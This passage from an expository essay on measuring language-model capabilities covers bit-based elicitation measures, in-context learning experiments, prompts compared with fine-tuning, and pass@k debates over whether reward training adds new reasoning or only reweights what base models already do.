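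A defender of the price view can accept these cases, because the view was meant to replace the distinction between revealing and building. The number of bits measures how much help is necessary, but not what the help does. A tester can therefore use it to judge how easily a user could unlock a model, but not to determine what the model could already do.

### Format and rare questions

A small number of bits may also supply something other than the skill being tested, such as the answer format that the scoring program expects. This could partly explain why Olmo3-32B rose to 72.2% with about 1,400 bits, especially since its starting score was so low.

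Learning the format adds a burst of bits to the excess description length early on. Suppose every reply has to begin with the words "The answer is". A model that already knows all the answers has a loss of 8 bits on these words the first time and none afterwards. A tester who adds up the loss on every word would find that the model had absorbed 8 bits, although it learned no mathematics. Donoway and colleagues recommend either counting only the words that contain the answer, which would give zero bits in this example, or teaching the format separately beforehand.

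Averaging also distorts the measure. If a rule lowers the loss by 2 bits on only 1% of the test questions, the average improvement is 0.02 bits per question. A tester could easily overlook such a gain, even if that 1% contained all the dangerous questions. Nor does the measure distinguish a model that has grasped a method from one that exploits a regularity in the data, since both predict the answers better.

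### Whether the price is relative too

Excess description length depends on how the tester trains the model. Donoway and colleagues prove this by comparing two learning rates, which determine how far each update moves the weights. With a rate ten times smaller, the loss falls more slowly and the early examples take more bits to encode, even if both runs end at the same test loss. The steady learner in the table might therefore have had the ability all along and only been trained with small steps.

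The total also depends on the batch size, even when the model and the data stay the same. Developers usually train on several examples at a time, and every example in a batch counts at the loss the model had before that update. Suppose again that one update lowers the loss from 2.0 bits to 0.1. With one example per update, the total is 1.9 bits. With ten per update, each of the first ten examples contributes 1.9 bits, for a total of 19. With all 100 in one batch, the total is 190.

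Donoway and colleagues call this dependence "not a defect but a feature", because some training methods extract information from data more efficiently than others. They advise testers to keep the method fixed when they compare models or tasks. But then the result is a fact about a model together with a method, as one would expect on the relative view. A different method might reverse the order of two models.

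A tester can't avoid this by taking the lowest value over all possible training methods. Alice and Bob agree on the method before she sends anything, so their agreement adds no bits to the total. They could agree on one that replaces the weights with those of a fully trained model after the first example. The loss would drop at once and the excess description length would be tiny, even for a model that started with random weights. The measure therefore makes sense only for a restricted class of training methods that don't already contain the ability.

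Task complexity avoids this trick because the training script and any stored weights count towards the length. It is the length of the shortest program of any kind, so the tester doesn't have to choose between prompts and fine-tuning. Once the task and the score are fixed, the true minimum depends only on the weights and the programming language. Changing the language shifts it by at most a fixed number of bits, however long the program is, because a program in one language can simulate the other. That shift matters little for a program of 5 million bits, but it could easily exceed the 1,400 bits that Olmo3-32B needed. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't count any Python libraries towards the length, and they note that someone could abuse this rule by putting a whole solution into a library.

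In this respect, task complexity is closer to the fixed-property view, though the property is a curve showing how many bits each score requires, and nobody can measure it exactly. The reported bit counts are relative in practice, since they depend on which prompts, data sets and adapters the researchers tried. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' formal test also resembles the relative definition. They call a model adaptable to a task if a program of at most b bits brings it to a score of δ, and they leave both numbers open because they see no principled way to choose them.

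Even with exact program lengths, we could not always rank two models. Suppose one model needs 5,000 bits to reach 60% on the algebra problems and 5 million to reach 80%, while another needs 40,000 bits to reach 60% and 50,000 to reach 80%. The first model needs fewer bits if a user is satisfied with 60%, but a hundred times as many as the second if the user needs 80%.

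## Whether help in the prompt finds an ability or supplies one

A hint about the answer format and a grammar book both stop helping when the session ends, but only the book contains words and rules that the model may never have seen. The distinction between revealing and building an ability therefore applies even within a single session. Researchers usually discuss it in connection with in-context learning, where a model's answers improve when its prompt contains demonstrations. The demonstrations might help the model find an ability it got in training, or they might supply one.

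### Demonstrations with random labels

If a model learned a task from its demonstrations, wrong answers in them should make it perform much worse. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this on six language models with 774 million to 175 billion weights, using 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions, such as whether a review is positive. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations, with either all correct labels or labels picked at random.

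The random labels lowered scores only slightly compared with correct labels, by an average of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, and the models generally still did much better than without demonstrations. Even when every label was wrong, a model trained further to use demonstrations kept 92% of its gain in classification and all of it in multiple choice.

Min and colleagues then changed other features of the demonstrations. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in three of four set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the text, as it normally does. When the prompt contained only texts or only labels, instead of pairs, the models did about as well as without demonstrations, or worse. So the models apparently used the demonstrations to identify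 the kind of text, the possible answers and their format. Their ability to tell a good review from a bad one must have come from training.

Min and colleagues point out that whether this counts as learning depends on the definition. The models mostly didn't pick up the connection between texts and labels from the demonstrations, so they learned the task only if learning includes adapting to the format and the possible answers. There were exceptions to the average results, including a collection of sentences about finance on which random labels lowered one model's score by nearly 14 points.

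### Inference about which task is meant

Xie and colleagues proposed a theory in 2022 that fits these results. As Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) summarise it in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, a model learns many tasks in pretraining and then treats the demonstrations as evidence about which of them the user means. A simple version of this inference is

p(y | x, D) = the sum over all tasks t of p(t | D) × p(y | x, t)

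where x is the new question, y is a possible answer and D is the set of demonstrations. The demonstrations affect only p(t | D), which is how probable each task is. How to do a task, p(y | x, t), comes from training.

Suppose a model assigns equal probability to 1,000 tasks, one of which is judging whether reviews are positive or negative. A review with the correct label is 100 times as probable in this task as in any other. A review with the wrong label is still 10 times as probable, because the words "positive" and "negative" would be even less likely in arithmetic or translation. After three correctly labeled reviews, the model assigns a probability of 99.9% to the judging task. After three wrongly labeled reviews the probability is only 50%, but after six it also reaches 99.9%. With 16 demonstrations, wrong labels would make almost no difference to this probability.

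If this were the whole explanation, demonstrations would only reveal abilities the model already had. Min and colleagues therefore suggested that in-context learning may fail when the model hasn't already learned how a task's questions relate to its answers.

### Labels without a meaning

Pan and colleagues tested this by replacing the labels with numbers, letters or symbols. A positive review might have the label 1 and a negative one the label 0, and they drew a new assignment for each test question. They also removed any instructions that would give the task away. Since the model could not have seen these pairings in training, they used its score with these labels to measure task learning. They used its score with ordinary labels assigned at random to measure task recognition, because random pairings contain no information about how to label a text.

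They compared models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families on 16 data sets. Task recognition hardly depended on the size of the model or the number of demonstrations. With eight demonstrations, the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, was about 10 points better than chance. At task learning, small models did no better with more demonstrations, but large ones improved steadily. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with meaningless labels as with the correct ones.

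This result limits what we can conclude from the random labels. As Pan and colleagues note, Min and colleagues mostly tested models with 13 billion weights or fewer, and random labels harm larger models more. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) report in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that recognition and learning compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning. All the models in the label experiments date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to how much a current model takes from its demonstrations.

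But even the large models may not have learned much from the meaningless labels. There are only two ways to assign 0 and 1 to positive and negative reviews, so the assignment contains one bit of information. A model that can already tell the reviews apart only has to work out that sentiment is the relevant difference and which number stands for which sentiment. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that models may connect the patterns in the demonstrations to concepts from pretraining, which would make task learning an advanced kind of recognition. To show that a prompt can supply more than this, researchers need a task with a lot of content the model has never seen.

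### Translation from one grammar book

Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia, comes close to meeting this condition because almost no Kalamang text is on the web. Tanzer and colleagues made a test, *Machine Translation from One Book*, in which a model gets a grammar of Kalamang in its prompt and must translate sentences to and from the language. They suggested that models could learn to translate this way.

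The 500-page grammar contains explanations and more than 1,000 example sentences with translations. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, separated the two and gave them to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which could take in the whole book. The scores in the table, from 0 to 100, measure how much the characters and words of a translation overlap with those of a reference translation.

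| Help in the prompt | Length in words | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Example sentences and word pairs only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples take up less than a fifth of the book but account for nearly all of its benefit. For translation into English, adding the explanations didn't help. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher than the examples alone, but this gap shrank to 0.7 points when Aycock and colleagues laid the examples out more clearly, with a word-by-word analysis. The explanations by themselves roughly doubled the scores, but they contain Kalamang words. Across all the prompts, the share of test vocabulary in the prompt predicted the score well, and the explanations gave no significant advantage beyond the vocabulary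 they added.

So the prompt did supply something, mostly vocabulary. The Kalamang word for dog is *bal*, and the model could not have worked that out from other languages. The model's weights contributed the ability to find a relevant example, match its words to their translations and write a fluent English sentence. Aycock and colleagues found only modest signs that the model could use grammar too. Adding a long list of grammatical features, such as the usual word order, to the examples made the model better at telling which of two sentences had scrambled words. The list also raised its score for labelling the parts of Kalamang words, but only from 45.4% to 46.1%. The translation test had just 100 fairly easy sentences, so small differences in its scores mean little.

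*Cartridges* (2025) and *SIEVE* (2026) still use this test. Both describe a shorter extract of about 50,000 tokens and 375 sentence pairs, and *SIEVE* prints no examples so that the material won't leak into training data. If it did leak, a later model might be able to translate *bal* as dog without the prompt. The same prompt would then reveal that ability in one model and build it in another, so we can't tell which it does from its text alone.

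### Reading a prompt as a temporary change to the weights

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that the contrast between prompting a model, which leaves its weights alone, and building something new in it is less sharp than it looks. Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. In each block, an attention layer combines information from the context, and a small network then processes the result for each token. This network first multiplies its input by a table of weights, W.

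As an example with single numbers in place of tables, suppose W is 3. Without the context, the attention layer passes on a 2 for a certain token, and the network computes 3 × 2 = 6. With the context, the attention layer passes on a 4, and the network computes 3 × 4 = 12. A network without the context would also compute 12 if W were 6, so the context has the same effect on this token as adding 3 to W.

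For a full block, the change is

ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

where a is the attention layer's output for the token without the context and a′ is its output with the context. In the example, this gives 3 × (4 − 2) × 2 / 4 = 3. Among all the changes that produce the right input for the rest of the network, this is the smallest, as measured by the sum of its squared entries. It also has a very simple form, since every row of the added table is a multiple of the same row. Blocks in which the signal can also bypass the network need a second adjustment, to a set of constants that the network adds at the end.

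Dherin and colleagues checked the formula on a ten-layer transformer they had trained to continue linear functions from examples. Its results with the context differed from its results with the changed weights by about one part in a million. In *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Innocenti and Achour (2025) derive a version of the formula that covers every token and every block, and confirm it on a five-layer transformer. They leave a test on language models to future work, and their result covers only one step of generating text.

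The equivalence is exact, but the model doesn't change its weights or calculate what the change would be. The equivalent change also differs from token to token. If the attention layer passed on 5 for another token without the context and 6 with it, the network would compute 18, and the equivalent weight would be 18 / 5 = 3.6 instead of 6. So no single set of changed weights reproduces the context's effect exactly for every question, although Dherin and colleagues found a fixed change that came close in a one-block model.

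The equivalence holds for any prompt and any weights, so it isn't evidence of learning. A page of gibberish in the prompt of an untrained model is also equivalent to a change in the weights. Dherin and colleagues write the changes, as the prompt gets longer, in the form of gradient descent, the standard method of training, but they point out that anyone can write a series of changes this way. Their comparison with real training is more informative. When they fine-tuned the small transformer on the same examples it had received in the prompt, its errors fell in a similar way and the weights moved in similar directions. This suggests that the transformer can do something like learning from a prompt, at least for the linear functions it was trained on.

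The formula works the same way whether the prompt contains a hint about the format or a grammar book, so it doesn't distinguish revealing an ability from building one. But it weakens one reason for thinking that prompts only reveal abilities, since a prompt's effect on any one token is the same as that of some change to the weights.

### Three parts of the gain from a prompt

A preprint from October 2026 offers a way to divide up what a prompt contributes. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, measure the gain from a context in bits. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of p₀ without the context and p with it, the gain is log₂(p / p₀). They prove that the average gain has three parts:

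average gain = I(Q; Z) + KL(P ‖ p₀) − decoding loss

Q is the answer the model has to predict, and Z is what it retains from the context. I(Q; Z) is the information Z contains about Q. The prior repair, KL(P ‖ p₀), is the average number of bits wasted because p₀, the model's probabilities before it sees any context, differs from P, the true frequencies of the possible answers. The decoding loss is how far the model's predictions fall short of the best possible predictions from Z.

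Suppose a club tosses a coin each day to choose between the passwords "dax" and "wug", and a user asks the model for today's password. Without help, the model gives each password a probability of 1/8 and spreads the rest over other words. The table shows the gain from three prompts.

| Prompt | Information stored | Prior repair | Decoding loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A list of the two possible passwords | 0 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
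| The list and today's password, which the model ignores | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| The list and today's password, which the model uses | 1 bit | 2 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits |

The list raises the probability of the correct word from 1/8 to 1/2, a gain of 2 bits, without giving any information about which word is correct today. Today's password adds the remaining bit. The model gains 2 bits whether the prompt omits today's password or the model ignores it, so the gain alone doesn't show which happened.

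These parts closely resemble revealing and building, though Chlon and Huang don't present them as a theory of the two. Prior repair is like revealing because it can come from a context that contains nothing about the particular answer, much as the girl with the puzzles only had to hear what counted as a solution. Chlon and Huang use it to explain why demonstrations with random labels help, since these still show the format, the subject and the possible labels. Stored information is closer to building, because the model couldn't have worked out today's password, or the meaning of *bal*, without the prompt.

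The resemblance fails when the help is a method. Suppose a prompt explains long division to a model that can't divide. The answer to 391 ÷ 17 follows from the question, so the explanation adds no information about the answer for someone with unlimited computing power. Under the formula, the model's whole improvement would count as prior repair, though most people would say the explanation built an ability. Xu and colleagues designed usable information for this kind of problem, so it takes into account what an observer can compute.

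The evidence is also narrow. The formula is a mathematical result, but Chlon and Huang tested its use for choosing between context and fine-tuning only on a transformer with 104,194 weights, on GPT-2 from 2019, and on models that don't process language. They used larger language models, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-mini, only to test whether a passage supports a claim, by comparing the model's confidence in the claim with and without the passage. Given one supported and one unsupported claim picked at random, this method would rank the supported one higher 91% of the time.

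### The same facts in the context and in the weights

The three-part formula also applies to fine-tuning, where the trained weights are what the model retains. If a context and a fine-tuned model hold the same information about a question, any difference in the gain must come from how well the model uses that information. A controlled comparison suggests that this difference can be very large.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same new facts either in its prompt or through fine-tuning. One data set described fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of *A Journey Through Time*. In the training data, some celebrities' names always came before their descriptions, and the test asked for the name that fits a description. With the whole data set in its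 prompt, the model got nearly all of these questions right. After fine-tuning, it got almost none right and chose names that had come after descriptions in training.

The fine-tuned model can reverse a statement, since it does so easily when the statement is in the prompt. It most likely failed because its weights stored the fact in a form it could use in only one direction. Putting the fact in the prompt gave the model information it lacked and let it use an ability it already had, while fine-tuning only supplied the information.

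To keep the model's existing knowledge from helping, Lampinen and colleagues also wrote facts with invented words. In one data set they replaced the words in real relations between animals and objects, so that "dogs are mammals" became "gruds are abmes". The model had to reverse such facts or combine two of them into a conclusion. It again did better with the facts in context than after fine-tuning on them, though the difference was smaller than with the celebrities. When the only training fact about a category was its parent category, context hardly helped. The fine-tuned model did better than chance on reversals in this data set, perhaps because related facts pointed to the same answer.

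Lampinen and colleagues also improved fine-tuning without adding outside facts. They gave a language model the training data in its context, had it write rephrasings, reversals and conclusions, and added these to the training set. Fine-tuning on the larger set often worked even better than putting the original facts in the context. The added sentences followed from the facts already there, so their benefit came from making those facts easier to use. A tester who saw only the poor score after ordinary fine-tuning might wrongly conclude that the original training set contained too little information.

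Putting examples in the prompt doesn't always work better than fine-tuning on them. With Chlon and Huang's tiny transformer, prompting worked better as long as the model could read all the examples in its context. When it could read only the last eight, fine-tuning worked better from 128 examples on. In the Kalamang study, a small translation model fine-tuned on the book's example sentences scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, about the same as Gemini with the whole book in its prompt. But that comparison involves two different models. When Aycock and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini itself on the sentences, it scored 6 to 12 points lower than with the same sentences in its prompt. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two methods on formal languages, whose rules researchers can define exactly.

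### An experiment for a single task

To test whether a prompt reveals an ability or builds one, a tester can combine the controls from these studies. Suppose a model is converting weights from an old system of units, and a page of conversion rules raises its score from 20% to 75%. The tester then tries two other pages, each with fresh copies of the checkpoint. One has the same layout and kinds of numbers but omits the conversion rules, much as Min and colleagues kept the form of the demonstrations but removed the correct pairing. The other gives consistent but altered rules that make different answers correct. The table shows two possible outcomes.

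| Prompt | What the tester counts | Mostly revealing | Mostly building |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | Correct answers | 20% | 20% |
| Same form, no rules | Correct answers | 70% | 25% |
| True rules | Correct answers | 75% | 75% |
| Altered rules | Answers that follow the altered rules | 10% | 70% |

In the column for revealing, the page without rules produces 50 of the 55 points of improvement, so the model must have known most of the conversions already. It also keeps using those conversions when the rules on the page contradict them. In the column for building, the page without rules produces only 5 points, and the model changes its answers to follow the rules in the prompt.

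The pattern in the building column has another possible explanation. The model might know the true rules but not think of them until it reads them, like the children who could rehearse a list but didn't until someone suggested it. It might also follow altered rules because the user seems to want that. The tester should therefore ask further copies for the rules directly, in several wordings, and check how much probability they give to each correct number. If the model already gives "14" a high probability when a user asks how many pounds are in a stone, the page only reminded it. A low probability is weaker evidence that the model didn't know the number, since a better question might have elicited it.

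Invented material avoids most of this uncertainty. If the tester makes up the units and draws new conversion rates at random for each copy, the correct rates can only have come from the prompt. The same approach works for methods. Lampinen and colleagues invented a procedure for transforming mathematical expressions, gave the model examples that used some combinations of the procedure's rules, and tested it on other combinations. In these preliminary experiments, too, the model did better with the examples in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them, especially when there were few examples.

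However, such an experiment shows only that a prompt can supply this kind of content. It doesn't show that a prompt did so in a case where the model might already have known the real rules. It also shows only where the new content came from. A model that converts invented units correctly has learned the rates from the prompt, but it could already multiply. For nearly any task, a successful answer depends on both the prompt and the weights, so the tester has to say which contribution the conclusion is about.

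## Whether fine-tuning uncovers an ability or creates one

A tester can remove a page of conversion rules from the prompt and see how the model does without it, but can't remove what fine-tuning supplies, because training mixes it into the weights. If a model fails at long division and its fine-tuned copy succeeds, the tester still has to work out whether the original already had the ability or training created it. One way is to test the original checkpoint much more thoroughly, for example by sampling hundreds of answers to each question instead of one.

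Researchers have made this comparison mostly with reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer, for example against a key. This training greatly raises scores in mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about whether it gives a model new ways to reason or only makes it use its old ones more reliably.

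### Counting successes over many attempts

Most of the dispute turns on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Sampling exactly k answers gives a noisy estimate. Researchers therefore sample a larger number, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer.

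Suppose 2 of a model's 100 answers to a question are correct. One answer picked at random has a 2% chance of being correct, so pass@1 is 2%. If someone picks 50 at random, the chance of missing both correct answers is 50/100 × 49/99, or about 25%, so pass@50 is about 75%. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives only 64% for p = 2% and k = 50. It is exact when p is the true success rate, but when p is an estimate, its result is too low on average.

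The measure shows how reliable a model is when k = 1, and roughly how many questions it can solve at all when k is in the hundreds. If reward training gave a model new abilities, the trained model should stay ahead of the base model however large k becomes.

### Base models that overtake their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning often doesn't add to a model's reasoning capacity. They compared Qwen and Llama base models, with 7 to 32 billion weights, with versions trained on rewards, giving each pair the same prompts, without worked examples, from six collections of mathematics problems. The trained models did much better on single attempts. As the number of attempts per problem, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On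 the Minerva collection, the largest base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. The pattern was similar in programming and in questions about pictures, where the starting models had already had some fine-tuning.

The researchers also checked which questions each model solved at least once. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, a 7-billion-weight base model solved 23. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In one batch of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including one the starting model missed.

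Yue and colleagues conclude that reward training makes a model find correct answers more efficiently but doesn't take its reasoning beyond the limits of the base model. Some of their results are more mixed. The table shows the percentage of problems a 7-billion-weight Qwen model solved in one attempt and within 256 attempts, at different points in its training. The Omni-MATH problems come from competitions and are much harder than those in MATH500.

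| | Omni-MATH, k = 1 | Omni-MATH, k = 256 | MATH500, k = 1 | MATH500, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| After 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 150 steps, the trained model was still slightly ahead of the base model on MATH500 at k = 256, and only slightly behind on Omni-MATH. Most of the decline came with longer training. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms at k = 256, all six beat the base model on MATH500, by up to 1.2 points, and three beat it on Omni-MATH. The gains at k = 256 are far smaller than the gain of about 40 points on single attempts.

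Distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, gave a different result. The model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored clearly higher than its base model at every k tested. Yue and colleagues interpret this as a real expansion of what the model can do, since the stronger model's solutions can contain methods that the weaker one lacked.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

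A base model might do well at large k by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 tries. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) therefore proposes counting a question as solved only if a stated share of the attempts is correct. This removes lucky guesses, but also the rare real successes that a large k is meant to find.

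To check whether correct answers were lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind every correct answer to questions that a model got right in fewer than 5% of attempts. On a collection of school mathematics problems, the base model had solved 25 such questions, and for 24 of them at least one solution was sound. On AIME, the figure was 5 out of 6, excluding one unclear case. Guessing also can't easily explain the programming results, because a solution has to pass a whole set of tests.

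Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) automated this check in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if the answer is correct and a second model approves the reasoning. On this measure, a trained model with 32 billion weights beat its base model at every k up to 1,024. They argue that reward training improves reasoning, and that plain pass@k hides the improvement because it also counts lucky answers.

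The argument depends on the judge. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested it by changing one number in the middle of each of 720 correct solutions. Wen and colleagues' judge approved 90% of the originals and 92% of the altered versions, and two larger judges did no better at telling them apart. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning also made little difference, though a single wrong number is easier to excuse as a slip. The two larger judges mostly checked whether the final answer was right and whether it agreed with the reasoning. With newer models, CoT-Pass@K also differed from pass@k by only 4.1 points on average, compared with 19.7 for the generation of models that Wen and colleagues had used. Wen and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence that the base model's successes were lucky. The solutions that Yue and colleagues read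 suggest the opposite, though there were only a few dozen.

### Longer training and lost questions

The training may have been too short to produce anything new, as Liu, Diao and colleagues argued in their 2025 paper on ProRL, a method of prolonged reward training. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), they hold that prolonged training does extend what a model can solve and keeps the trained model ahead. Wen and colleagues read the ProRL paper as suggesting that earlier experiments had stayed within one subject, such as mathematics, and had stopped before the model could explore.

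In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom had also worked on ProRL, tested this claim on the ProRL models. They sampled up to 16,384 answers per question from both the trained models and the 1.5-billion-weight model that ProRL started from. Of 3,404 questions, one trained model solved 48 that the starting model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics. But it failed on 175 that the starting model solved at least once.

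Chance alone would produce some gains and losses. If a test run allows k attempts at a question and the model has a 1/k chance of success on each, it solves the question in about 63% of runs, so two runs of the same model would often give different results. But chance should produce about as many gains as losses, and here there were more than three times as many losses as gains.

Individual tasks show both effects. On hard puzzles about colouring the points of a network, ProRL training raised success on a single attempt from 12% to 96%, but the starting model also reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task of counting animals' legs, the trained model led on single attempts, 28% to 4%, but trailed after 1,024 attempts, 30% to 40%. On three other tasks, the trained model stayed ahead at the largest number of attempts Wu and colleagues tried.

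*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a fall in pass@k can also hide real gains. Developers often sample only eight answers per problem during training. If one of the eight is correct, the model's success rate is probably high enough for pass@256 to be nearly 100%. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it still narrows the ways the model answers. In the paper's experiment, going from 5 to 20 passes through the training problems raised pass@1 on two difficult collections from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

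Chen and colleagues then updated a model only on problems where all eight answers were wrong, which raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult collections. In ordinary training, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times also became solvable, but more became unsolvable. So reward training can apparently slightly extend the range of problems a model can solve, although the usual method narrows it overall. Because the training is expensive, most of these studies use models with at most 32 billion weights, and the results may not hold for the much larger commercial models.

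### New combinations of old skills

It is hard to know what a base model has learned about mathematics from its enormous training text, so several groups have designed artificial tasks for which they know what skills a model has before reward training begins.

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model functions that change a string of letters. One function might reverse the string and another might double every letter, so applying both to "abc" gives "ccbbaa". After the model learned the functions separately, reward training on combinations enabled it to apply pairs it had never seen together and longer chains than any in the reward training. Ordinary training on the same data had no such effect. The new skill also carried over to a different kind of task if the model already knew that task's single steps.

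The reward training had to include combinations of functions. In a post about the same experiments, Yuan and colleagues report that a model rewarded only for single functions got very good at those but couldn't combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) found a similar result in mathematics. Reward training on two skills separately often raised scores on each above 69%, but rarely taught models to solve problems that needed both. Scores also stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) adds that training on combined tasks does improve the separate skills.

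Rewarding combinations isn't always enough, however. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of calculations in which each result feeds into the next. Reward training extended the skill to chains of three to five parts when a model's earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. Without those, reward training achieved nothing, even though the model could do every part separately. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

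The disagreement may come down to whether the model ever succeeds by itself. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), models had to apply four string functions in a row. With reward training alone, they scored below 3%, because they hardly ever produced a correct answer for the training to reinforce. After a warm-up on examples of combined functions, they scored about 40%, and reward training then raised this to about 50%.

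On some artificial tasks, the advantage from reward training does last as k grows. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a model learned to use facts from memory and facts from its context as separate skills, and reward training taught it to combine them. The trained model stayed well ahead of its starting version up to k = 512. When the starting model had not learned enough of the separate skills, its score matched the trained model's by k = 32. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found that reward-trained models playing a game of combining given numbers to reach a target could build kinds of calculation that had not come up in training.

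Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, could check every step a small model took. The model first learned rules for rewriting strings of symbols, then got a reward only if its final string was correct. After reward training, it solved problems that the starting model rarely solved even with many more attempts. They argue that the starting model had only "weak procedural ingredients", which reward training built into reliable strategies. This happened only if the first stage of training had organised the rules into procedures that reward training could later shorten.

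### How training close to the base model reweights its answers

Many developers add a penalty to reward training that keeps the trained model close to its starting point. Let p₀(y) be the probability that the base model gives the answer y, q(y) the probability after training, and R(y) the reward. The best trained model is then the one that maximises

average reward − β × KL(q ‖ p₀)

where KL(q ‖ p₀) is the average of log(q(y) / p₀(y)) over the trained model's answers. It is zero if the two models are the same and grows as they move apart. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

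At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. Each small addition to the probability of y changes the total at a rate of

R(y) − β × [log(q(y) / p₀(y)) + 1]

so this rate must be the same for every answer. Solving for q(y) gives

q(y) = p₀(y) × exp(R(y) / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies each of the base model's probabilities by a factor that depends only on the reward. Li and Liu use this formula to explain how training can transform a model's behaviour without adding anything to it.

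Suppose a base model gives a correct answer with probability 0.01 and a particular wrong answer with probability 0.5. The correct answer earns a reward of 1 and every other answer earns 0. The wrong answer starts out 50 times as likely, so the correct one overtakes it when exp(1/β) is more than 50, that is, when β is below about 0.26.

| Penalty strength β | Correct answer | Common wrong answer |
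|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 49.2% |
| 0.256 | 33.6% | 33.6% |
| 0.2 | 60.0% | 20.2% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 0.2% |

Before fine-tuning, the model could already solve the problem within a few hundred attempts, as pass@k would have shown. Someone who saw only single attempts would think the model had suddenly learned to solve it.

The formula can't explain why trained models fail some questions they could answer before training. When correct answers get a higher reward than wrong ones, the formula raises the total probability of a correct answer to every question, so pass@k could never fall. The losses must come from differences between real training and the formula. Real training learns from a few samples instead of all possible answers, and it uses one set of weights for every question, so an update that helps with one question can harm another.

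The penalty is also often too weak to keep a model close to its base. Yue and colleagues left it out of their main comparison of algorithms and used a β of only 0.001 when they tested its effect. Under the formula, that would let training multiply a probability by e¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³⁴. ProRL kept the penalty but periodically replaced the base model in the formula with the latest trained version. Each replacement lets the factor apply again, so four full rounds with a β of 0.4 would have the same effect as one with a β of 0.1.

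Reward training can reinforce only answers that the model produces, which is the stricter limit in practice and the one that Greenblatt and colleagues met with their locked models. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model therefore has no successful attempts to learn from on problems just beyond its reach, where it most needs new ways of reasoning. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise holds that reward training mainly reweights the model's own samples unless something outside the model helps it explore.

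### Li and Liu's four regimes

Li and Liu sort the effects of training by how easily the base model could already produce the behaviour.

| Regime | The base model before training | What training can do |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | Often behaves as wanted | Make the behaviour dependable |
| Tail reweighting | Succeeds in a few attempts out of many | Make the rare successes common |
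| Barrier-crossing discovery | Almost never gets through the steps in between | Succeed if search, tools or feedback on single steps help the model through |
| Unsupported | Gives the behaviour no chance at all | Nothing, without new information or a different model |

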